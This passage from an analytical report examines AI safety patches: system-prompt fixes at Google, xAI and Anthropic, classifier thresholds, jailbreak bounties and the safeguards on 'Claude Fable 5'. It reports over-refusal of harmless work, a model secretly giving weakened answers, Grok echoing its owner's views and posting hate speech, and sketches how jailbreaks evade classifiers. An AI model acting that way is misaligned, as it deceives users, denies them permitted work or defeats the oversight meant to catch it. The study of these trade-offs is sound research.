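The last three rows show that much of a problem can remain after an instruction is added to the prompt. With the safety instruction, the Gemma model still gave unsafe answers to two in five harmful requests. The test was hard because the researchers had trained the models to comply, and they had little reason to perfect an instruction that served only as a baseline. They did not measure false refusals, so these rows don't show whether the instruction also made the models refuse harmless requests. An instruction to be fair and unbiased had even less effect, reducing the share of Llama 2's sentences that contained gendered words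 from 29% to 28%.

Safety prompts can also make newer models refuse more harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested attacks in which the model has to piece together a harmful request from a long text. A safety prompt substantially improved the results of all three models, but it raised complete refusals of harmless requests from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 4.7% to 11.7% for the open model GPT-oss-20b. A developer who tested only the model's response to the attack would miss this increase. The improvement shows that even a well-trained model can gain from an instruction when its training has left a particular gap, as is the case after many incidents.

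*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) compared system prompts that put helpfulness first with ones that put safety first. In its preliminary tests, changing the system prompt alone could substantially raise or lower refusals, and the prompts that stressed safety made over-refusal worse.

### Gemini's images of people in 2024

An instruction can make answers worse as well as block them. Google's Gemini chatbot had both problems in February 2024, three weeks after Google launched a feature for creating images. The faulty correction was a planned safeguard rather than an emergency patch, and Google's explanation does not mention a system prompt, but the case still illustrates a broad rule with missing exceptions.

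In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini's image generation to avoid known faults of image generators and to show a range of people. Someone who asks for football players, for instance, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". According to Gizmodo (2024), the results included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings.

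Raghavan also said that the model had over time become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some entirely harmless prompts. Users reported that it apparently would not create images of white people. Raghavan denied that Google wanted it to refuse to create images of any group, but did not explain why it had become more cautious.

As an emergency measure, Google switched off all images of people, Morris (2024) reported on 22 February in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. This immediately stopped the historically false images, but it also blocked every picture of a person that the generator would have got right.

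A better rule would have asked for a range of people unless the user specified a particular kind of person or a historical setting. Google missed this exception, which is obvious in hindsight, in a safeguard it built before launch. Someone writing a patch within hours of an incident has even less time to think of exceptions.

### The changes to Grok's prompt in 2025

xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, several times in 2025. Most of these changes were not safety patches, but they show that a few words can affect unrelated conversations.

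On 14 May Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes one user who asked about a picture of a dog and received a long reply about killings of white farmers. Grok also raised the subject when asked about a baseball player's performance. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company restored the previous prompt and promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock.

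On 7 July a software update restored old instructions to Grok's prompt on X. They were live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok had been posting antisemitic replies, and xAI staff looked for the cause with ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed. They identified three lines, according to the company statement quoted in Willison (2025). One asked Grok to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. That would do no harm on most posts, but in threads containing hate speech, Grok put matching the earlier posts ahead of responding responsibly. OpenAI's prompt for the sycophantic version of ChatGPT had contained a similar instruction about the user's tone.

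Later that month xAI wrote a true emergency patch. Its new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion on a topic, it sometimes searched for the views of Musk or xAI and adopted them. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines that xAI added in response. xAI instructed Grok to base its responses on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching the web or X when asked about these.

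The second line probably hinders some reasonable requests. For example, a user might ask Grok to find out what newspapers had reported about its behaviour that month, and the patch discourages that search. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to the instruction, which would make the restriction harder for that user to get around. No published test shows how often the line hindered such requests.

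The company seems to have considered at least part of the patch temporary. A developer wrote in a comment in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025).

A system prompt intended to change a model's answers broadly may change them unevenly. The New York Times tested Grok's political answers as xAI revised its instructions that summer. The Decoder reports that by 11 July the changes had shifted the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Testing only the economic questions would have given a wrong idea of the new prompt's effect.

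### A measured loss in Claude Code

None of the Grok cases includes a measurement of lost usefulness. Anthropic published one for Claude Code, its programming tool, but the company had added the line that caused the loss to shorten answers, not as a safety patch.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, explains that Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. On 16 April the company released the model with a new line in Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls (steps where the model runs a command or opens a file) to 25 words. It also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality.

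When users complained that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that one of the lines caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic took that line out on 20 April, four days after adding it.

The figure is limited evidence because it comes from one evaluation in the broader set, and Anthropic said the line was harmful in combination with other changes to the prompt. The complaints are even harder to interpret because two other problems also affected users. Anthropic had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort in March, and a separate bug had made the model lose track of its earlier reasoning.

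Still, the case shows that an instruction about message length can reduce code quality, and that several weeks of tests can miss the effect. A safety instruction could also reduce code quality unnoticed, since its author would naturally test whether it stops the reported harm but might not think to test it on programming tasks. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might lower the quality of the model's work will also go through a longer trial and a gradual release.

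### What prompt patches do well

A prompt patch is easy to undo. Once Anthropic and xAI identified the lines at fault, they could delete them without retraining a model. Most of the delay came from noticing the problem and finding its cause. A developer can also remove a single sentence, run the same tasks on the same model and measure how much that sentence reduces performance, as Anthropic did.

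Deleting an instruction may not restore the old behaviour if the developer has also changed something else. In February 2025 xAI removed instructions that had stopped Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. The Decoder found that Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer than before, although xAI said the prompt had not changed again. The Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden control.

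A prompt is also easy to publish, because it is already written in plain language. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's chat products, and its archive goes back to July 2024, according to Willison (2026), who has used it to compare one model's instructions with the next model's. Outsiders learned of the words that xAI added to its surname patch because they were published on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

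Publishing system prompts helps only if the published record is complete. Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July replies was missing from its published prompt history. The company was updating that history by hand, and he suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. *When AI guardrails backfire* objects that users of Claude Code could neither see nor remove the line on message length.

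When a developer publishes a patch, outsiders can test the model with and without it, which they can't do with a hidden classifier. Anthropic's system prompts for its apps don't apply to software that connects to Claude through the API. A researcher can therefore use the API to send Claude a set of tasks with the published prompt attached, then delete the patch from the prompt and send the same tasks again.

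## How a classifier threshold trades missed harm for blocked work

An instruction in the system prompt leaves the decision to block a request to the model that writes the answer. A safety classifier scores each request and blocks it if the score crosses a threshold set by the developer. The developer can use these scores to estimate in advance how many more requests a stricter threshold will block, which isn't possible from reading a new line in a system prompt.

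### From written rules to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such a classifier. The developer starts with two lists of rules in plain language, one of forbidden topics and one of permitted ones. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list included obtaining restricted chemicals, and the permitted list included school experiments, common medicines and the chemistry of baking.

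A language model with no training to refuse then writes requests that fit each rule, and answers to them. Other software translates and rephrases these examples. It also applies known jailbreaks, prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards, so that the classifier learns to recognise disguised requests. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless requests from contractors and fine-tunes a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

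The finished classifier gives every request a score, in effect its estimate of the chance that the request is harmful. A second classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, updating the score after every token (a word or part of a word). The system cuts the answer off once the score passes the threshold and can't reverse that decision, so one stray high score is enough to end a long harmless answer.

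The permitted list is as important as the forbidden one because the classifier learns from it what not to block. Sharma and colleagues found that adding training examples from the permitted list improved resistance to attacks by more than 40%. In preliminary experiments, they also reduced false positives by finding topics that one version of the classifier blocked too often, adding them to the list and retraining.

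### What happens when the threshold moves

Two rates describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold:

true-positive rate = harmful requests flagged ÷ all harmful requests

false-positive rate = harmless requests flagged ÷ all harmless requests

A lower threshold flags more requests of both kinds, so both rates rise.

If 10 out of one million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will block about 10 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one block in a thousand is correct, even though the classifier is right about 99% of each kind of request. Most blocks are mistakes because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one.

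Suppose a harmful answer gets past the classifier, and the developer lowers the threshold until it catches 99.9% of harmful requests. The effect on harmless requests depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, as in the signal detection formulas that Gupta and Tanwisuth applied to system prompts, the false-positive rate rises to about 5.9%. The table also shows a higher threshold for the same classifier.

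| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Harmful requests blocked, of 10 | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 90% | 0.037% | 9 | 370 | 1 in 40 |
| Original | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Lower | 99.9% | 5.9% | 9.99 | 59,000 | 1 in 5,900 |

The lower threshold blocks 49,000 more harmless requests than the original and catches, on average, 0.09 more harmful ones. That is roughly 550,000 mistaken blocks for each extra harmful request caught. If each mistaken block wastes one minute, that adds up to about 9,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, per extra catch. Losing that much time would be justified to stop someone from building a chemical weapon but not to stop an offensive joke.

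A larger share of blocks is correct when harmful requests are common. If 100,000 of the million requests were harmful, the original threshold would block 99,000 harmful requests and 9,000 harmless ones, so more than 90% of blocks would be correct. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts therefore makes a classifier's blocks look far more reliable than they will be in ordinary use.

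A weaker classifier can gain much more from a lower threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal activity to identify jailbreaks. One detector for the open model Llama 3 caught an average of 17.4% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 0.6% of harmless prompts from real users. Lowering the threshold until it flagged 3.2% of those prompts raised the average to 74.2%.

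The change can also be abrupt. Against one kind of attack on Llama 2, the same detector's true-positive rate jumped from 11.4% to 100% as its false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Real scores can cluster in ways a bell curve doesn't predict, so a developer has to examine them before estimating what a small change in the threshold will do.

### Why a false-positive target can fail in use

A developer can set a threshold by scoring a sample of harmless requests and picking the score that only a small share, such as 1%, exceed. Sharma and colleagues used a more elaborate method, searching for the pair of request and answer thresholds that caught the most attacks within several limits on false positives. Under one limit, the false positive rate could rise by no more than half a percentage point on longer conversations from real users.

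Such a limit may not hold for requests that differ from the sample. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of instructions. One detector then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the model it guarded, because the curated instructions tended to get lower scores. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), rates differed even between two collections of real conversations, with thresholds that flagged 1% of one flagging 2.0% to 3.6% of the other.

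When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds using real prompts, false positives returned to roughly the intended level, but the detectors missed more attacks. The share of attacks caught by a simple detector guarding the open model Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. Much of its earlier detection rate had come from a threshold so strict that it also flagged 16.4% of real users' harmless prompts, more than three times the target. A developer who tests a patch only on curated prompts could therefore misjudge both how much protection it gives and how much work it blocks.

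### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's published results show how far better training can improve the trade-off, but the best-known figures from 2025 describe different systems. In the main human test, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get ten forbidden answers about weapons from a guarded model. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across the questions. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the guarded model, a prototype, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a public product.

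The low refusal figure comes from later classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved method to the prototype's original rules. Refusals fell to about 1.74% of traffic, and the new classifiers stopped more of the attacks sampled from the human test. Changing the threshold alone would have improved one of these results and worsened the other. The comparison favours the new version, though, because the testers had designed their attacks against the old one.

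The mistakes were concentrated in advanced chemistry. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions in a general chemistry test but 26.05% in a graduate-level one. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. A working chemist would have met refusals far more often than the 0.38-point average.

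Further testing found weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made little sense without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, an "exchange classifier" that reads the request and the answer together. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

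To reduce the compute needed, Anthropic added a detector that uses very little compute to check the main model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. The detector can have a low threshold because a false alarm only leads to a second check. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The table compares the successive designs, with compute shown as a percentage of the previous generation's.

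| System | Live requests refused | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 100 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Anthropic ran the final system in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The refusal rate was 0.05%, or 500 requests per million. If only 10 requests per million were harmful, at least 490 of those 500 refusals would be mistakes.

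Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, down about a third from their figure of 0.073% for the previous generation. This is a closer comparison than the one they draw with the 0.38% from 2025, which comes from a different classifier and sample. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs. Its clearest advantage is that it uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

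The evidence on robustness is encouraging but less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. At the previous generation's rate, the same number of attempts would have found about four serious weaknesses, but even at that rate, chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the questions and the payments since the earlier rounds. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find methods that worked on all the questions against the version with two classifiers in sequence, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

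### Lowering the threshold or retraining

Lowering the threshold doesn't change the scores, so the classifier gets no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Retraining can reduce both missed harm and blocked harmless work because it changes the scores themselves.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives before-and-after figures from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that retrains its classifier when customers' traffic or its own testers reveal a gap. The old classifier missed most requests for help with gambling but flagged two-thirds of harmless requests framed as role-play.

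| Threat | Version | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Before retraining | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Gambling | After retraining | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play | Before retraining | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Role-play | After retraining | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The classifier's d′, a signal detection measure of how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones, rose from 0.7 to 4.5 for gambling and from 1.5 to 4.1 for role-play. Changing only the threshold would have left d′ roughly the same. A higher threshold for role-play, for example, would have blocked fewer harmless users but let more attacks through.

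A hurried developer has good reason to lower the threshold first. It takes minutes and needs no new examples, whereas Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours labelling data and retraining for each new threat. Public pressure also favours lowering it, because everyone can see the harmful answer that got out, but few people will report a harmless request that the patch blocked. Developers seldom publish their thresholds, so outsiders can't easily tell how often they lower them.

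Lowering the threshold may not stop the reported attack. In one test by Tehabsim and colleagues, a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt only 9% of the time. The developer would have to block most harmless prompts to catch most of those attacks.

Some classifiers also leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested one that reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were either zero or one. With false positives limited to 1%, it caught only about a tenth as much harmful content as it did without that limit. Its developer would need to retrain it or change its instructions.

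### Training on a handful of reported attacks

After an incident, a developer may have only a few examples of the attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much defences could learn from so few. They used six kinds of jailbreak and gave each defence as few as one successful example of each kind. A language model then tried to write 1,000 variations of each kind. The strongest method fine-tuned an existing classifier on these variations and an equal number of harmless prompts.

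This reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by an average of 99.6%. The reduction was 93.6% for modified versions that the classifier had not seen. The generated variations lowered the average success rate across both groups from about 12% to 1.3%. In another method, a language model wrote text patterns to match the attacks, much like an automated blocklist. This also worked well against the original kinds of attack, but it lost more of its effect when the attacks changed.

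Peng and colleagues reset the fine-tuned classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data the same as before. Otherwise, the classifier might have caught more attacks just by blocking more prompts of every kind. Refusals rose only slightly on separate harmless prompts, but these came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that also supplied the harmless training examples. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may have improved partly by adapting to WildChat, so false positives could rise more on other traffic.

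Sangfor's process also depends heavily on harmless examples. It starts with at least 30 examples of the failure and generates about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For gambling, the harmless examples are all about gambling too, such as material that discourages it, so the classifier can't do well by blocking the whole topic. The cycle takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

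When Ming and colleagues trained a version of their classifier only on examples the old one had got wrong or was unsure about, it did worse. On gambling, it had a false-positive rate of 8.8% instead of 1.5% and caught 89.9% of harmful requests instead of 98.9%. A patch trained only on recent failures could have the same problem, because its training data would leave out the easy cases the classifier already handled correctly.

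These results come partly from Sangfor's own employees. The false-positive rates were measured on harmless requests related to each threat, so they don't predict how much of a company's total traffic the classifier would block. The process failed on one of 15 threats, an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples.

Training against one attack can also weaken protection against others. One detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested compares each prompt with a bank of harmful and harmless examples. They replaced 200 of the harmful examples with ones resembling a single kind of attack, then reset the threshold to meet the same 5% false-positive target. The table gives the share of attacks caught before and after the change.

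| Guarded model | Targeted attack | Average of 11 other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |
| Llama 2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |

On three models, the detector got much better at catching the targeted attack and somewhat worse at catching the others. On Mistral, it got worse at both. Replacing the same 200 examples with ordinary harmful ones lowered Mistral's average for the other attacks only to 41.7%, so most of the decline on that model came from the targeted examples. The experiment changed a set of reference examples without fully retraining a classifier, but it gives developers reason to retest old attacks after every patch.

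Even a fast and accurate patch comes after the first failure. Peng and colleagues note that rapid response works best when each failure does little harm and an attacker needs a long series of answers to do serious damage. If a single answer could cause a disaster, the developer has a stronger case for blocking some probably harmless requests from the start, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

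## Claude Fable 5: a patched classifier from June to November 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with deliberately broad classifiers, tightened them in an emergency three weeks later and loosened them three times by November. It announced each change, so outsiders can trace the patch from the incident that prompted it to the releases that relaxed the same safeguards. Anthropic gave far less detail in these announcements about how much harmless work each change blocked or allowed.

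### The margin that Anthropic planned

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity, but released Fable 5 to the public with new classifiers for four subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists them as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival.

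Anthropic restricted biology most broadly, blocking almost all biology queries at launch because waiting for a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. For cybersecurity, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch but still chose a much larger safety margin than for any earlier model.

After the model returned in July, Anthropic published a list of the cyber requests that its classifiers should and should not block. "Dual use" describes work that can help both attackers and defenders.

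| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

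Users began complaining about blocked work immediately. Some were blocked on their first message, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Hyrax (2026) reported a likely explanation from the researcher Mike Famulare, which was that the names of connected tools and the vocabulary of a system prompt could trigger the classifier regardless of what the user wanted. A genomics researcher with several biology tools connected might therefore have been blocked after typing a greeting. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

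Fable 5 was available for only three days in June, so that month's reports of blocked work all predate the patch.

### A hidden restriction becomes visible

At first, when the classifier for frontier AI development flagged a request, such as one about the infrastructure for training large models, Fable 5 still answered but gave deliberately weaker help without telling the user. The possible methods included changing the prompt and steering the model's internal activity, according to the original system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

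AI researchers and policy experts objected on social media within hours of the launch. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the restriction "secret sabotage". On 10 June Anthropic apologised, told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the restriction visible. By 11 June it had changed the system card and was sending flagged requests to an Opus model instead.

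This change was a hurried response to criticism, but it was not an emergency safety patch. Anthropic had planned the restriction before launch, and the complaint was about honesty, not a new danger. Still, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives, which are often a drawback of patches too. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* explains that a hidden restriction can be narrower because it is harder to bypass. When a block is visible, a determined user learns that one wording has failed and can try another, so the classifier has to cover more variations.

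Users can report a classifier's mistakes when they can see that it has intervened. With the hidden version, a researcher who got a weakened answer could not have known whether the question, the model or a classifier was the cause, so a lack of complaints would have been weak evidence that the classifier was making few mistakes.

### The Amazon report and the suspension

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic later said the order followed the Amazon researchers' report of a bypass.

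Anthropic withdrew both models but objected to the order. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind, so consistently recalling models over them would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Its main evidence was a comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. The report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested at least eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce that demonstration. The draft severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic published after the model's return gives its lowest rating to a bypass that adds nothing to attackers' existing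 tools.

The comparison is good evidence that the contents of the report were not especially dangerous. Anthropic also said the bypass exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but the comparison is weaker evidence for that, because it covered only the reported vulnerabilities and not what the same method might have found in more difficult code. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, and that only the safeguards stop Fable 5 from doing the same. A government could therefore reasonably worry about a bypass that appeared within three days of launch, even if its first results were minor.

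Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations, the US government and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. According to Anthropic, none of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, by 12 June. This supports Anthropic's claim that serious bypasses were hard to find, but gives little indication of how many narrow ones remained.

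Tom's Hardware reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is odd, because the old version was in use when the government ordered the suspension.

Amazon helped Anthropic review the evidence and joined its effort to write a common standard for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic did not say whether Amazon's researchers agreed that their finding was minor. Anthropic's account is the main source for the views of the government and Amazon, and the company had a commercial interest in making the finding look unimportant.

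The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

### What the patch blocked

Anthropic patched Fable 5 even though it considered the finding minor. When the model returned on 1 July, its new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said the model might still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

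The 99% is a true-positive rate for a single technique. A classifier that Peng and colleagues trained on a few reported attacks did less well against modified versions of those attacks. Anthropic's announcement gave no separate figure for modified versions of the Amazon technique.

It is hard to identify much harm that the patch directly prevented. If Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration, anyone the patch stopped could have used that weaker model instead. Fable 5 also passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found capable of identifying the same vulnerabilities.

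The patch may have been worthwhile mainly because it helped end the suspension. For more than two weeks, nobody outside the company could use Fable 5. Wrongly blocking even one coding request in 20 would have been a small loss by comparison. Once the model was back, though, the relevant alternative to the patch was a narrower classifier.

The mistaken blocks affected programmers, as Anthropic had warned, even though Anthropic lists debugging among the uses that the classifiers should allow. Its announcement did not include the rate of mistaken blocks before or after the patch.

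In July, many users thought Fable 5 had become less capable. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that BridgeBench, an outside benchmarking group, reran its tests and found that the model was unchanged but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. This rerouting could explain the users' impression, but the tests don't show how much of the apparent decline came from the patch, because the launch classifiers also rerouted requests.

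The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reported that harmless requests still triggered the safeguards during these weeks and that some sessions stopped partway through a task. Such an interruption can waste more time than a refused question because the user may have to check the unfinished work before continuing.

Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). A block rate based on Claude's own traffic would not count the requests these users sent elsewhere.

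### The August biology update

The first loosening, on 7 August, narrowed the planned biology restriction and did not affect the cyber patch. It cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products, and people could more easily get help with interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

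A figure for one product helps to separate the effects of the planned restriction from those of the patch. Noqta reports that the update reduced fallbacks of every kind on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, by 67%, the biggest improvement among its products. Let b be the share of Claude.ai fallbacks that came from the biology classifier before the update. If biology fallbacks on Claude.ai also fell by 85% and all others stayed the same, then

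0.85 × b = 0.67

b ≈ 0.79

On these assumptions, nearly four in five fallbacks in the chat service came from the biology restriction that Anthropic had planned before launch. The June patch could account for at most part of the rest. The patch probably mattered more in Claude Code, where people mainly write and debug software. The smaller improvement outside Claude.ai is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

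At launch, blocked biology requests went to Opus 4.8, but by August the remaining blocked requests went to the newer Opus 5. A user whose harmless question triggered the classifier therefore got a better substitute answer than in June.

### Fable 5.1 changes the rule

Anthropic changed its policy on finding vulnerabilities when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), anyone could now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Users could also have it write inputs that demonstrated a vulnerability, but not working exploits. Anthropic still blocked searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers without the source code are more likely to study.

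The new policy appears to permit much of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Two months after deploying a classifier to stop that behaviour, Anthropic considered similar work acceptable for every user of a more capable model. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether it removed the June classifier or retrained it to match the new policy.

Anthropic reported a 60% reduction in cyber false positives, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. The policy change probably accounts for some of the drop in blocks, because a classifier stops fewer requests when its rules allow more of them, even if it gets no better at recognising harm. Anthropic's test of the safeguards on a sample of real traffic is better evidence that programmers faced fewer mistaken blocks. An AI grader had labelled the work in that sample purely defensive, and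 Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5.

Axios also listed an 85% reduction in interventions on medical and biology questions. This was probably the August improvement reported a second time, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

The release also produced the closest thing to a direct measurement of lost usefulness. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult technical tasks. The two models share weights but have different safeguards. paddo reproduces the results and Anthropic's explanation of why they differ.

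| Model | Score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42.0% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |

The gap of 5.1 percentage points between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 amounts to three or four of the 66 tasks. Anthropic attributed it to tasks on which earlier, less precise cyber safeguards had intervened. paddo notes that the benchmark covers subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computer-aided design, and has no cybersecurity tasks. The safeguards therefore interfered with useful work that they were not meant to stop.

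The scores alone are less conclusive than paddo suggests. Each has a standard error of about two points, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points if the errors are independent. Chance alone would then produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. Anthropic's explanation is stronger evidence because the company could see which tasks the safeguards had interrupted. The words "earlier" and "less precise" also suggest that the safeguards Anthropic finally released with Fable 5.1 would have lowered the score by less.

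This comparison measures the effect of the cyber safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the June patch. The published table had no matching score for Mythos 5. That score would have helped show how much usefulness the patched Fable 5 had lost.

The rise in AutomationBench scores from 17.1% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1 reflects both a better model and a more generous treatment of blocked tasks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5 scored zero on any task in this test of business work where the safeguards intervened. For Fable 5.1, an Opus model completed such tasks instead.

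### Fable 5.2 and the remaining blocks

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing across Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, it had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

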